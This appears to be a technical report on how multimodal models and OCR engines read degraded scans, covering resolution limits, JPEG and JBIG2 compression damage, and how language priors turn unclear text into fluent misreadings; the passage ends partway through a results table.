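# Reading text in degraded documents, scans and compressed screenshots with multimodal models

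## How a multimodal model reads a page, and how many pixels each letter gets

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts an image of text, such as a scanned letter, a photographed receipt or a screenshot, into characters that a computer can search, copy and calculate with. Archives use OCR to make old documents searchable, and companies use it to get names and amounts out of invoices and forms. Special-purpose engines did this work for decades, but since about 2023 a growing share of it has gone to multimodal models, which are language models that also take images as input. The best-known families are Claude, Gemini and GPT. Research papers also call these models vision-language models, VLMs or MLLMs.

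Multimodal models are good at reading degraded documents. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) ran seventeen OCR systems on 175 microfilmed pages, most of them typewritten, from the years of the Uruguayan military dictatorship. They scored each page by its character error rate (CER), which is the number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the text, divided by the length of the correct text. The median CER was 1.72% for Qwen 3.6, the best multimodal model, and 11.86% for Tesseract, a long-established free OCR engine. However, the multimodal models' remaining errors are different in kind from Tesseract's and harder to spot, largely because the two types of system work differently.

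### Two designs and how each one fails

An OCR pipeline processes a page in a sequence of separate steps. One program finds the layout of the page (columns, tables, headings), another finds the lines of text, and a recogniser turns each line into characters. A last step may check the result against a dictionary. Modern pipelines use neural networks for most of this, but as Gardella and colleagues point out, the steps still run in sequence, so an early mistake spoils everything after it, as when the line finder misses a line and the recogniser never gets it.

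The recogniser works mostly from the shapes of letters, so when those shapes are lost, its errors tend to be obvious. In ccoderun.ca's *Tesseract and Image Dimensions* (2022), a programmer ran Tesseract on the same passage of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms at five font sizes. At 20 points the text was correct apart from white space. At 14 points there were 8 small differences, and at 10 points there were 29, most of them like "freedons" for "freedoms". At 8 points the engine produced fragments such as "treedons tn canede", which any spelling checker would flag. At 6 points Tesseract detected no text at all, which is worse because a missing line leaves no mark in the transcript.

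A multimodal model writes out the page directly from the image, without such a chain. Specialised document models, such as DeepSeek-OCR and PaddleOCR-VL, are small multimodal models trained mainly on transcription, and they generate text in the same way. The output is nearly always readable, whatever the state of the image. One of the Uruguayan pages had a region with no recoverable text. The prompt told the models to insert a marker wherever they could not read the text, but most of them wrote plausible words there anyway. Different models wrote different words, which Gardella and colleagues take as a sign that the words came from the language prior, a model's expectation of which text is likely, whatever the image shows.

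This contrast doesn't always hold. Some of the multimodal models in the same test repeated a few tokens over and over, often at a long row of dots, which is as easy to notice as Tesseract's garbled output. Others skipped parts of a page. And when a pipeline misreads one digit in a number, the result is still a valid number, so the error is hard to notice.

### One page, from pixels to text

Suppose a clerk scans an A4 letter at 300 dots per inch (dpi) and sends it to Claude. The scan is 2,480 by 3,508 pixels.

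The service first shrinks any image that exceeds the model's limits. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the exact rule. Neither side may be longer than a set number of pixels, and the whole image may not use more than a set number of vision tokens, the units into which a model divides an image before reading it. On the "standard" tier, for older Claude models, the limits are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. For Claude 4.7 and later they are 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens. On a page-shaped image the token limit takes effect first, so people who know only the length limit will overestimate the resolution the model receives. By Anthropic's formula, the standard tier shrinks the clerk's scan to 924 by 1,307 pixels, a little over a third of its original width.

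Anthropic's example of an A4 page at 130 dpi is also resized to 924 by 1,307 pixels. On that tier, then, scanning a whole page at 300 dpi gains almost nothing over scanning it at 130 dpi. The service resizes the image without warning unless the sender has asked for an error instead.

The image is then divided into patches. For Claude, each patch is 28 by 28 pixels and counts as one token, according to Anthropic's *Vision*. The shrunken page has 33 columns and 47 rows of patches, or 1,551 tokens. On paper, one patch covers a square about 6.4 millimetres wide, enough for three or four letters of 10-point type side by side, plus part of the line above or below. The model therefore receives the text in patches rather than letter by letter, and the patch edges cut through letters wherever they fall.

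Tang and Shin (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give a compact account of the rest. An encoder $E$ turns every patch into a list of numbers, and a projector $P$ converts these lists into the form in which the language model handles pieces of text. For an image $I$ the result is

$$K = P(E(\text{patchify}(I))).$$

A decoder, which is the language model proper, then produces the transcription one token at a time. A text token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. With $q$ for the prompt and $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, the probability of a whole transcription is

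$$p(y \mid K, q) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, K, q).$$

Each new token depends on the image, through $K$, and on the text the model has already written, which together produce a single probability. The image dominates where it is clear, but where it is faint, the earlier text can determine the token. The output doesn't show which of the two did. Plain transcription also has no later step that compares the finished word with the ink.

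OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Its GPT-6 Astra keeps the clerk's page at full size by default, since the page needs 8,580 patches and the service rejects images only above 30,000. The "high" setting shrinks images to at most 2,500 patches, and OpenAI recommends the "original" setting for OCR instead. Google publishes only a token count for Gemini. From what Gemini 3.8 Flash could read, Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, estimate that its default setting behaves as if the long side of the image were about 2,300 to 2,600 pixels, which would leave an A4 page with roughly 200 pixels per inch. They also found that a Gemini token covers far more of the image than a Claude token does, so token counts are a poor guide to which company's model gets the sharper picture.

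These limits have risen a lot in a short time. Most of the early multimodal models tested in *OCRBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) took images of 224 by 224 pixels. When an A4 page is shrunk to that size, a 10-point capital is less than two pixels tall. The models could read a word that filled the image, but even then they relied heavily on knowing the word. Their accuracy fell by an average of 57% when the letters of each word were shuffled.

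### How letters lose their shape

Resizing is only the last of the losses. Damage can enter at four points on the way to the model, and it adds up.

Degradation begins on the paper. Ink fades, stains spread, and print on the back of a thin sheet shows through. Some text was unclear when it was typed or printed, because a worn typewriter ribbon left gaps in the strokes or too much ink filled the loop of an *e* until it looked like a *c* or a blot.

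Scanning adds further damage. At 100 dpi, a 10-point capital is about 10 pixels tall. Black-and-white scanning, or thresholding, turns every pixel darker than a chosen cutoff black and every other pixel white. If the cutoff is too dark, thin strokes vanish and letters break into pieces; if it is too light, neighbouring letters run together. *Tips for Document Scanning*, from the OCR software maker ABBYY, calls these "torn" and "stuck" letters and recommends greyscale for poor originals because it keeps more information about each letter. The Uruguayan pages were digitised from microfilm directly into pure black and white, so there is no greyscale version to go back to. A crooked sheet causes skew, or tilted lines of text, which mostly affects the line finder of a pipeline.

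Cameras bring other problems. Text blurs if the hand moves or the focus is off. The photographer's arm can cast a shadow, and the pages of a bound book curve away from the lens. In a photograph of a screen, the pixel grids of the camera and the display interfere and produce moiré, wavy bands that run across the text.

Pipelines lose much of their accuracy on text damaged in this way. Tang and Shin asked volunteers to film packages, books and other printed objects while walking backwards, so the text in each video went from clear to illegible. On the sharp opening frames, Google's conventional OCR service scored 0.82 on a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1, close to the 0.89 scored by a small multimodal model they had trained for the task. Over all frames, that model scored 0.73 and Tesseract scored 0.16.

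The last point where text can be damaged is digital handling, which covers the downscaling described above and lossy compression, which shrinks an image file by permanently discarding detail. Anthropic warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read, especially when repeated. The next section describes its effect on letters. Born-digital text, which never went through a printer, scanner or camera, can be damaged only at this point.

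Skew, curvature and soft shadows leave most of a letter's strokes intact, and software can undo much of the distortion. Thresholding, heavy blur, downscaling and lossy compression, however, discard detail. Beyond a certain point, a 3 and an 8 become the same grey smudge, and neither a person nor a model can tell from the smudge alone which digit it was. Any transcription of that digit has to rely on other information.

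### Misread letters and invented text

This is why it is useful to distinguish two kinds of error. Gardella and colleagues separate them by visual evidence. In a recognition error, the model mistakes a mark on the page for a similar one, such as a damaged *e* for a *c*. In a hallucination, it writes a word that fits the context but has no basis in the image or contradicts it. Their examples of hallucination include extra names in a list and one country in place of another. In most of their substitution cases the print was perfectly legible, so poor image quality is not the only cause. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the similar term "OCR hallucination" for errors on blurred, partly covered or low-contrast documents, and introduces a test set of identity cards, invoices and prescriptions, where a wrong entry can do real harm.

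The two kinds of error can be hard to tell apart. If a faded surname is transcribed as a more common one that shares three letters with it, the error could be either kind. For someone using the text, it is more useful to know whether an error is visible, and errors of the same kind can differ in this. Anyone can see the recognition error in "Freedons", but to notice a 3 in place of an 8, they would have to check the image. In this report, a *silent misreading* is any wrong transcription that carries no sign of being wrong, whatever the cause. *The Definitive Guide to OCR in 2026*, a practitioner's blog post, gives the example of a receipt total of $42.50 that comes out as $45.20. Silent misreadings matter most in critical fields, the values whose misreading changes a decision, such as an amount, a date, a name, a dose or an account number.

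Multimodal models sometimes report that text is unreadable. Vohra and Xu tested seven current models on random five-character codes printed far too small to read, with a reply format that let the models mark a code as unreadable. No model read any code correctly, but the models rarely marked one as readable. In the Uruguayan test, by contrast, the prompt also gave models an alternative to guessing, and most ignored it. The results probably differ because a model's language prior can't help it guess a random code but can help a great deal with a half-legible report in Spanish. If so, the risk of unflagged guesses is greatest on ordinary documents, where the surrounding text makes guessing easy.

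### Pixels per letter on an A4 page

How much of a letter survives the journey is a matter of arithmetic, and it is worth doing before blaming a model. Printers measure type in points, and a point is 1/72 of an inch. The point size refers to the full body of the type, which is taller than any single letter. In common typefaces a capital takes up about 70% of it, and a lower-case *x* a little under half. So

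$$\text{letter height in pixels} = \text{share} \times \frac{\text{points}}{72} \times \text{dpi} \times \text{shrink factor}.$$

Before any shrinking, a 10-point capital on the 300 dpi scan is 0.7 × 10/72 × 300, or about 29 pixels tall. The lower-case *x* is about 20 pixels tall. EasyRPA's *Evaluating and Enhancing Image Quality for OCR* quotes the same figure from Tesseract's documentation. In 6-point type, the size of many footnotes and contract terms, a capital is about 18 pixels tall and an *x* about 12.

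Shrinking the long edge from 3,508 to 1,568 pixels, a simplified case that ignores token limits, scales the page by a factor of 0.447. The 10-point capital drops to 13 pixels and the 6-point capital to 8, the same sizes a 134 dpi scan would give. The table adds the sizes that result from two services' published rules.

| What the model receives | Image size (pixels) | 10-point capital | 10-point *x* | 6-point capital | 6-point *x* |
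|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scan (GPT-6 Astra, default) | 2,480 × 3,508 | 29 | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | 1,623 × 2,296 | 19 | 13 | 11 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" setting | about 1,330 × 1,890 | 16 | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Long edge of 1,568, for illustration | 1,109 × 1,568 | 13 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Claude, standard tier | 924 × 1,307 | 11 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

Two studies have tested whether 7 pixels are enough. Vohra and Xu printed their codes at ten sizes on a plain background and measured how tall a capital letter must be for a model to get half the codes exactly right. On small images, which no service shrinks, that height was 6 pixels or less for all seven models, and between 4 and 5 for most of them. Services shrink large images, so the letters must be taller in the original. For a photo of 7,680 by 4,320 pixels at default settings, Vohra and Xu predict a minimum of 10 to 13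 original pixels on services that accept a photo that large. Tang and Shin found a similar limit using computer-generated eye charts. Most current models got at least 90% of the characters right down to a height of about 5 pixels, while GPT-4o, a model from 2024, needed 7.2.

The two results agree more closely than they seem to, because if errors are independent, reading half of all five-character codes correctly means reading about 87% of single characters correctly. Even at 90% per character, a ten-digit account number comes out entirely correct only about one time in three. Vohra and Xu's codes also left out look-alikes such as O and 0, which are common in real account and part numbers. So 5 pixels is the height at which reading breaks down, and critical fields need much taller characters.

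People need about as many pixels per letter as models do. Ohnishi and Oda (2020) explain in *Unresolvable Pixels Contribute to Character Legibility* that most of the information that identifies a letter lies in coarse detail, at one to three light-dark cycles across the letter. Each cycle takes two dots to draw, so a grid of six by six dots should be enough, although their own experiments found that people can read letters made of more dots at lower contrast. *Spatiotemporal Pixelization to Increase the Recognition Score of Characters for Retinal Prostheses* reports that five people with normal sight read English letters well enough on a grid of 8 by 8 pixels and without error at 10 by 10. The comparison with models is loose because the tests differ, but it means that a person can get a fair idea of what the model has to work with by looking at the shrunken image instead of the original scan.

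Older systems need larger letters. According to the documentation that EasyRPA quotes, Tesseract has very little chance of accurate results when the lower-case *x* is under 10 pixels high, and below about 8 it removes most of the text as noise. *Reading in the Dark with Foveated Event Vision* (2025) found that the errors of GPT-4o and Google's OCR service rise steeply once lower-case letters fall below 6 or 7 pixels. Given these figures and the table, 10-point text on a page with a long edge of 1,568 pixels is already too small for Tesseract, but a current multimodal model should still be able to read it if the page is clean. The 6-point text is near the limit for all of these systems.

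*ReadBench* (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on text rendered as images at 72 to 300 pixels per inch and found little difference in performance. Even at 72 pixels per inch, a 12-point capital is about 8 pixels tall, so with normal type sizes the whole range is above the point where letters become too small for the model to read. The result therefore doesn't show that resolution is unimportant for smaller letters.

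Whether a model can read a letter also depends on how many vision tokens the letter gets, not just on the detail in the file. Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, rendered passages with characters about 6 pixels tall and then enlarged the same images, which adds no information. The share of answers that Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, could transcribe rose from 49% at 9 pixels to 86% at 15, though only the number of vision tokens per character had changed. A small model can therefore fail to read dense text at heights where an isolated code would be easy.

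All these limits come from clean digital text. On their videos of real objects, Tang and Shin found that the accuracy of current models starts to fall at a text height of around 20 pixels, four times the figure for their eye charts. They measured whole words, including the parts of letters that rise above or hang below the line, so their heights are not quite comparable with those in the table. By their measure, the 10-point text on the illustrative page is about 17 pixels tall. That is ample for a clean scan, but a slightly blurred phone photograph of the same page, with text of the same height, would already be in the range where errors begin.

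## What lossy compression does to letters and digits

A letter's height in pixels limits how much detail the image can hold. Lossy compression keeps the number of pixels but changes their values, so a 12-pixel digit may carry less information than its size suggests. JPEG, the most common format for photographs, softens small text and surrounds it with faint specks. JBIG2, a format for black-and-white scans inside PDF files, can replace one digit with another while the page still looks sharp.

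### How JPEG stores a letter

JPEG works best on photographs, where brightness mostly changes gradually. It handles text less well because the image goes from white to black and back within a few pixels at each printed stroke.

The encoder separates brightness from colour and cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. A 10-point capital on a 300 dpi scan is about four blocks tall, while a small letter in a screenshot can fit inside one. For each block, the encoder then applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 pixel values as the strengths of 64 wave patterns, from a flat grey to a fine checkerboard. If $g(x,y)$ is the brightness of a pixel minus 128, the strength of the pattern with $u$ half-waves across and $v$ half-waves down is

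$$G(u,v)=\frac{\alpha(u)\,\alpha(v)}{4}\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} g(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16},$$

where $\alpha(0)=1/\sqrt{2}$ and $\alpha$ is 1 otherwise. This step loses nothing, since the 64 strengths are enough to rebuild the block.

The loss comes from rounding. The encoder divides each strength by a step size from a table and keeps only the nearest whole number. The steps are larger for finer patterns, because people are poor at judging the exact strength of fine detail. The quality setting scales the steps. In the most widely used software, quality 50 uses the example table from the JPEG standard, quality 75 halves its steps, and quality 10 makes them five times as large.

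Rounding also causes the ripples around letters. To draw a sharp stroke, many waves must add up at the stroke and cancel everywhere else in the block. After the encoder rounds them, they no longer cancel exactly, leaving faint bands or specks on the white paper. The ripples stop at the edge of the block. At quality 50, a thin black stroke on white leaves ripples of only a few grey levels out of 255, but they get much stronger at low quality settings.

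### A 6 that closes into an 8

The opening at the upper right of a 6 is what separates it from an 8. Suppose ink has spread in a bold 6 until only one slightly lighter pixel is left of that opening. The block around it has 63 pixels of ink at grey level 60 and one pixel at 90:

$$\begin{pmatrix}
60&60&60&60&60&60&60&60\\
60&60&60&60&60&60&60&60\\
60&60&60&60&60&60&60&60\\
60&60&60&\mathbf{90}&60&60&60&60\\
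60&60&60&60&60&60&60&60\\
60&60&60&60&60&60&60&60\\
60&60&60&60&60&60&60&60\\
60&60&60&60&60&60&60&60
\end{pmatrix}$$

The transform spreads this one pixel over nearly all the patterns, so each gets only a small part of it. The table lists the overall grey level, the three patterns that come closest to surviving at quality 50, and the finest pattern.

| Half-waves across, down | Strength | Step at quality 50 | Stored | Step at quality 75 | Stored |
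|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 (overall grey) | −540.25 | 16 | −34 | 8 | −68 |
| 2, 0 | −4.90 | 10 | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| 0, 2 | −4.90 | 14 | 0 | 7 | −1 |
| 2, 2 | 6.40 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 7, 7 (finest) | 7.21 | 99 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

At quality 50, every number except the overall grey rounds to zero. The decoder gets −34 × 16 = −544, divides by 8, adds 128 and sets all 64 pixels to 60. The gap is gone, and sharpening cannot recover it from this block. At quality 75, three patterns survive, but the pixel is decoded at only 64, in a soft patch with three of its neighbours. At quality 90, it is decoded at about 78, restoring a little over half of the original difference.

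The example is a deliberately difficult case for JPEG. If the gap were white paper at 255, several patterns would survive even at quality 50 and preserve part of the gap. JPEG mainly removes detail that is both tiny and low in contrast, so it does the most harm to text that is already hard to read, such as faded ink, blotted type and letters a few pixels tall.

The order of compression and resizing also matters. When a service shrinks the 300 dpi letter from the previous section to 924 pixels wide after JPEG compression, each JPEG block ends up about three pixels wide, and many of the ripples average out. A screenshot with 8-pixel letters has no spare resolution for this, because the damage is the same size as the letters.

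### Small coloured text

JPEG discards more colour detail than brightness detail. The encoder converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels, then usually keeps only one value per colour channel for each 2 by 2 square of pixels, which is called colour subsampling. An 8 by 8 block of subsampled colour values covers 16 by 16 pixels of the image. The standard table also rounds colour more coarsely than brightness.

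Black text on white loses nothing at this stage because the letters exist only in the brightness channel. Red text on white is also fairly safe because pure red has a brightness of 76 against 255 for white, so the letter shapes remain in the brightness channel even if their colour smears. Text is more vulnerable when it is about as bright as its background. Pure red on a medium green with a value of 130, for example, has almost no brightness contrast, so the letters exist almost entirely in the colour channels. In those channels, a one-pixel stroke becomes two pixels wide at half strength, and two strokes separated by a one-pixel gap merge. Red error messages on dark backgrounds, coloured stamps over print and highlighted table cells are all at some risk.

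### JBIG2 and the Xerox scanner fault

JBIG2 compresses black-and-white scans, which have no grey levels to round, by reusing the few dozen shapes that recur on a page of text. The encoder compares each mark with the shapes it has already stored and, if it finds a close match, records only the matching shape's number and the mark's position. Lossless JBIG2 also records the small differences between the mark and the stored shape, while lossy JBIG2 leaves them out. If the matching is too lenient, the encoder can match a 6 to a stored 8, and the decoder then prints a clean 8 where the 6 was.

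The computer scientist David Kriesel describes what this did in practice in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*. On 24 July 2013, he and his colleagues used a Xerox WorkCentre to scan and reprint a construction plan that showed each room's floor area in a box. On the copy, a room labelled about 22 square metres was next to a much larger room labelled 14. The numbers were crisp and well placed, and only their values were wrong. A WorkCentre 7535 made the same errors every time, while a WorkCentre 7556 produced different wrong numbers on each of three runs.

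A cost table scanned on the 7535 some weeks earlier had the same fault. A 65 had become an 85, which someone noticed only because the numbers should have been in ascending order. To test the machine, Kriesel printed columns of numbers in 7-point Arial and scanned them. Many sixes came back as eights, among correct sixes. The false eights had the dent on the left side of a real Arial 8, so the machine had pasted in whole characters rather than blurred a few pixels. He had switched OCR off, which ruled out a recognition error in the usual sense.

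Xerox's support staff didn't know such substitutions were possible. After the story spread in early August, the company pointed to warnings in its manuals and the machine's settings that substitutions could occur at the "normal" compression level. It recommended the factory default, "higher". A correction in HuffPost UK's *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel* repeated Xerox's incorrect claim that users would have to change two settings to see the problem. On 9 August Kriesel reproduced the errors at "higher" and 300 dpi, and on 12 August Xerox confirmed an eight-year-old software bug that could affect all compression levels.

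The first patches came out on 22 August and removed the pattern matching. Hundreds of thousands of machines needed them, and Xerox had no central list of customers, so nobody knows how many machines went unpatched. The patches also couldn't repair old scans, because wherever a shape was reused, the file no longer contains what was on the paper. Kriesel says the JBIG2 format was not at fault, since it has a lossless mode and Xerox seems to have left out the format's correction step. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security nevertheless banned JBIG2 for archival scanning in March 2015.

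If a scanner has replaced a digit with a clear 8, a multimodal model can transcribe the image correctly and still give the wrong digit. Asking a second model, zooming in or having a person compare the transcript with the image will all confirm the wrong digit, because the error is in the image. Readers can catch the error only by checking the paper original or the document's content, such as a sort order, a total or a plausible room size.

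### PNG, JPEG, WebP and repeated saving

| Format | What it discards | Typical effect on text |
|---|---|---|
| PNG | Nothing | None |
| WebP, lossless mode | Nothing | None |
| JPEG | Fine brightness detail and most fine colour detail | Specks around strokes, weak gaps filled in, coloured fringes |
| WebP, lossy mode | Much the same; always halves the colour resolution in each direction | Smoother smears, with a less obvious block pattern |
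| JBIG2, lossy mode | Differences between similar shapes | Sharp text, possibly with wrong characters |

PNG suits screenshots because it compresses large areas of identical colour well without loss. For phone photographs, it makes very large files and gains little over JPEG at a high setting. WebP needs more caution because the same file extension covers both a lossless and a lossy mode. Lossy WebP predicts each block from its neighbours and stores only the corrections, which usually gives smaller files than JPEG. The two formats use different quality scales, so a setting of 75 in WebP isn't equivalent to 75 in JPEG.

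A lossless format preserves only what it receives. A PNG made from a poor JPEG contains every ripple of that JPEG, exactly.

Saving the same JPEG again at the same setting, with no other change, does little further harm because the strengths are already multiples of the step size. But messaging apps typically shrink a photo and compress it at their own setting, and the next person may crop it before passing it on. Each of these changes leaves strengths that are no longer multiples of the step size, so the encoder rounds them again and the errors can build up. For example, a strength of 7 becomes 10 when saved with a step of 10, then 16 when saved again with a step of 16. A single save with a step of 16 would have stored 0. Most apps can send an image as a file or document instead of a photo, which usually avoids the shrinking and recompression.

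### What tests of compressed text have found

Few published tests measure how well multimodal models read text at different JPEG settings, and the most direct one covers only extreme compression. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, compressed OCRBench's 1,000 images at quality 1, 3, 5 and 6. Compared with its score on the uncompressed images, GPT-4o lost an average of 277 of the benchmark's 1,000 possible points across these settings. Eight open models lost an average of between 218 and 339. One of them, Qwen-Chat-7B, scored 311 at quality 6 and 173 at quality 1. Larger models in the same family did not lose fewer points.

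These figures describe a worst case for models that are now old, since nobody would choose quality 6 for an invoice. More usefully, Zhang and colleagues also retrained a small model's image encoder on compressed pictures to see how much of the loss came from unfamiliarity with JPEG damage rather than from missing detail. Retraining recovered 12.6 of the 17.8 points lost to JPEG on questions about which objects a photograph contains, but only 53 of the 339 lost on OCRBench. The retraining used photographs rather than documents, so training on text might recover more. Still, the result fits the worked example above, in which a better model can't recover a gap between strokes once it has been rounded to zero.

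The same study also tested generative codecs, newer compression methods that store very little data and use a neural network to redraw the picture. They did well on general scenes but badly on text. With one of them, StableCodec, GPT-4o lost 557 points, twice its loss with JPEG. A network that redraws plausible detail can presumably also draw a wrong letter that looks plausible, much as the Xerox scanners did. However, *End-to-End Semantic Preservation in Text-Aware Image Compression Systems* (2025) describes a neural codec trained specifically to keep text readable by OCR at file sizes where ordinary methods make it unreadable.

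Ordinary files mostly have quality settings between about 30 and 95, and the evidence for this range is indirect. *Intention-Aware Semantic Agent Communications for AI Glasses* (2026) reports that JPEG compression at quality 50 cut the average receipt or document image from 81 to 24 kilobytes, but lowered accuracy on some images that were already blurry. *How does Watermarking Affect Visual Language Models in Document Understanding?* (2025) tried compression at quality 30 to weaken watermarks printed over documents. This helped in some cases and hurt in others, because the compression damaged the text along with the watermark.

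Compression also affects models on visual tasks other than reading. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to identify fonts, sizes and styles, and compression lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score by as much as 10.2 percentage points. Recognising a font depends on the fine shape of strokes, as does telling a 6 from an 8. Compression can have a small effect even at high quality settings. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) found that changes between quality 70 and 90, which people can hardly see, reordered closely matched models on a task with small visual markers, but barely changed the order on a broader benchmark.

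*When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) tested whole documents but combined compression with other damage, converting clean PDF pages to 72 dpi greyscale JPEGs with a diagonal stamp. With Tesseract as the reader, the answer score fell from 0.825 to 0.244. A multimodal model reached a joint score of 0.756 for answers and evidence, against 0.825 on the clean originals. Part of its success came from context. Tesseract garbled a printed prefix, "b06:", into strings like "0%:", but the model could restore it because the same convention ran through the document, a cue that an account number lacks. The model did much worse on real scans, which were dirtier and longer.

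Many robustness tests leave out JPEG compression. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (Singh, 2026) tested only blur, noise and low resolution, and the OCR-Robust benchmark has no JPEG condition. So there is no published error rate for, say, 8-pixel digits at quality 60. Given how JPEG works, a quality setting of 90 or more is probably harmless for clean black text of normal size, and the risk is greatest for small, faint or coloured characters. An organisation that has to compress its documents can measure the effect by saving a few dozen pages at several settings and comparing the model's reading of the critical fields with a transcription checked against the originals.

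### Checking a file

The first thing to check is the file's format. A file name can be wrong, but free tools such as ImageMagick's `identify` command identify the format from the file's contents. PDF and TIFF files can hold either lossless or lossy images, so the extension doesn't show which kind a file contains. For a PDF, the command `pdfimages -list`, from the free Poppler tools, lists every image with its resolution and encoding. Images listed as "jbig2" need a closer look, because the list doesn't distinguish the lossless mode from the lossy one. At high zoom, the printed eights on a real scan all have slightly different ragged edges. If many of them are identical pixel for pixel, the encoder has reused shapes, and any important number needs checking against the paper original.

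`identify` estimates a JPEG's quality setting from the rounding table in the file, since the file doesn't normally record the setting itself. The estimate covers only the last save, so a photo that went through a messaging app at quality 50 and was then saved at 95 will show up as 95.

Earlier compression leaves other traces. At 400% zoom, the background right next to a letter in an untouched screenshot is usually a single flat colour, so grey specks there mean that the image was once a lossy file, even if it is now a PNG. A faint grid with lines every 8 pixels points to JPEG, and a different spacing suggests that someone resized the image afterwards. A phone photo with no camera data and a long side of a round number of pixels, such as 1,600, has probably been through an app. In each case, the best remedy is to ask the sender for the original file.

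## Why a misreading comes out as fluent text

When blur or heavy compression leaves little evidence of a letter, a multimodal model relies on its language prior. The prior favours likely text, so a misreading usually looks like an ordinary word.

### A rare surname and a smudged digit

Suppose a faded letter comes from a Mr Mortin. The *o* has broken up, so the name could also be Martin. Bayes' rule gives the standard way to combine the two sources of information. For any candidate word $w$,

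$$P(w \mid \text{image, context}) \propto P(\text{image} \mid w) \times P(w \mid \text{context}).$$

The first factor is how well the word explains the marks on the page, and the second is the prior. Say the marks fit Mortin twice as well as Martin, but Martin is 50 times as common. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{Martin})}{P(\text{Mortin})} = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{50}{1} = 25,$$

which makes the probability of Martin 25/26, or about 96%. The image pointed to the right name, and the wrong one won easily.

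This is rational. If the numbers are right, 25 of every 26 such smudges are the name Martin, so writing Martin every time gives the fewest errors, though all of those errors affect people called Mortin.

Clear print should reverse the result. If a sharp scan favours Mortin by 5,000 to 1, the combined odds are 100 to 1 for Mortin. But a multimodal model doesn't calculate the two factors separately, and its single probability for each token may put too much weight on the prior. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (Liu, Shu and colleagues, 2025), models shown a motel sign edited to read "MMOTEL" still answered "MOTEL", although the extra letter was visible. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2026) found in *PAR* that models rely less on the image as their output gets longer, which would make such errors more likely towards the end of a long page.

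A smudged digit in an account number might be a 3 or an 8. All ten digits are about equally common there, so the prior barely helps the model choose. If the image favours the 8 by 3 to 2, the model writes 8 and is wrong in 40% of such cases. With three digits like this in one number, the chance of getting all three right is about 22%. The model had a probability for each candidate, but the transcript includes only the most likely one, so a digit with a 60% chance of being right looks as certain as a name with a 96% chance.

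### DeepSeek-OCR and its 64 vision tokens

The less a model gets from the image, the more it depends on the prior. DeepSeek-OCR is an extreme case by design. In *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025) investigated whether a picture of a text could be a more efficient input to a language model than the text itself.

The encoder cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and merges every 16 patches into one vision token. At the smallest setting, it first shrinks the page to 512 by 512 pixels, which leaves 64 tokens in an 8 by 8 grid. On an A4 page, each token then covers an area of about 26 by 37 millimetres, enough for several lines of text. The next setting uses 640 by 640 pixels and 100 tokens.

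Wei and colleagues define the compression ratio as the number of text tokens on the page divided by the number of vision tokens. They measured precision, the share of the output that was correct, on 100 English pages.

| Text tokens on the page | Pages | Ratio with 64 vision tokens | Precision | Ratio with 100 vision tokens | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 7 | 10.5 | 96.5% | 6.7 | 98.5% |
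| 700–800 | 28 | 11.8 | 93.8% | 7.5 | 97.3% |
| 800–900 | 28 | 13.2 | 83.8% | 8.5 | 96.8% |
| 900–1,000 | 14 | 15.1 | 85.9% | 9.7 | 96.8% |
| 1,000–1,100 | 11 | 16.5 | 79.3% | 10.6 | 91.5% |
| 1,100–1,200 | 8 | 17.7 | 76.4% | 11.3 | 89.8% |
| 1,200–1,300 | 4 | 19.7 | 59.1% | 12.6 | 87.1% |

The model was about 97% correct at ratios up to 10 and about 60% correct near 20, though the last figure comes from four pages. Wei and colleagues suggest that longer pages did worse because their text blurred at these image sizes and their layouts were more complex. The model has larger settings for everyday work, which use 256 to several hundred tokens per page.

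The high scores on short pages are surprising because shrinking an A4 page to 512 pixels leaves a 10-point capital about 4 pixels tall, close to the height at which the models in Vohra and Xu's test could no longer read random codes. Larger type on the short pages may partly explain the scores, but DeepSeek-OCR probably also inferred words from partial evidence.

### What happened without linguistic cues

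Liang, Ying and colleagues tested that explanation in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (January 2026). They rendered the text of 112 English pages from the same benchmark as clean new images, removing the linguistic cues in stages. First they replaced key words with absurd ones that looked similar, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly". In another version, they swapped two letters in 10% of the words. Finally, they replaced all the text with made-up words of 2 to 10 random letters in mixed case.

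With 64 vision tokens, precision was 88% on the ordinary text, 77% with the absurd words and 78% with the swapped letters. It fell to about 20% on random letters. The errors at the intermediate stages were fluent. For example, the model transcribed "ayreadl" as "already".

Liang and colleagues gave the ordinary and random texts to eleven other systems as well. The table shows some of them.

| System | Ordinary text | Random letters |
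|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-OCR, 64 vision tokens | 88.0% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, 100 vision tokens | 95.2% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, 256 vision tokens | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| HunyuanOCR | 97.8% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 98.7% | 56.8% |
| MonkeyOCR 3B | 97.4% | 80.0% |
| PaddleOCR-v5 (pipeline) | 94.4% | 89.5% |

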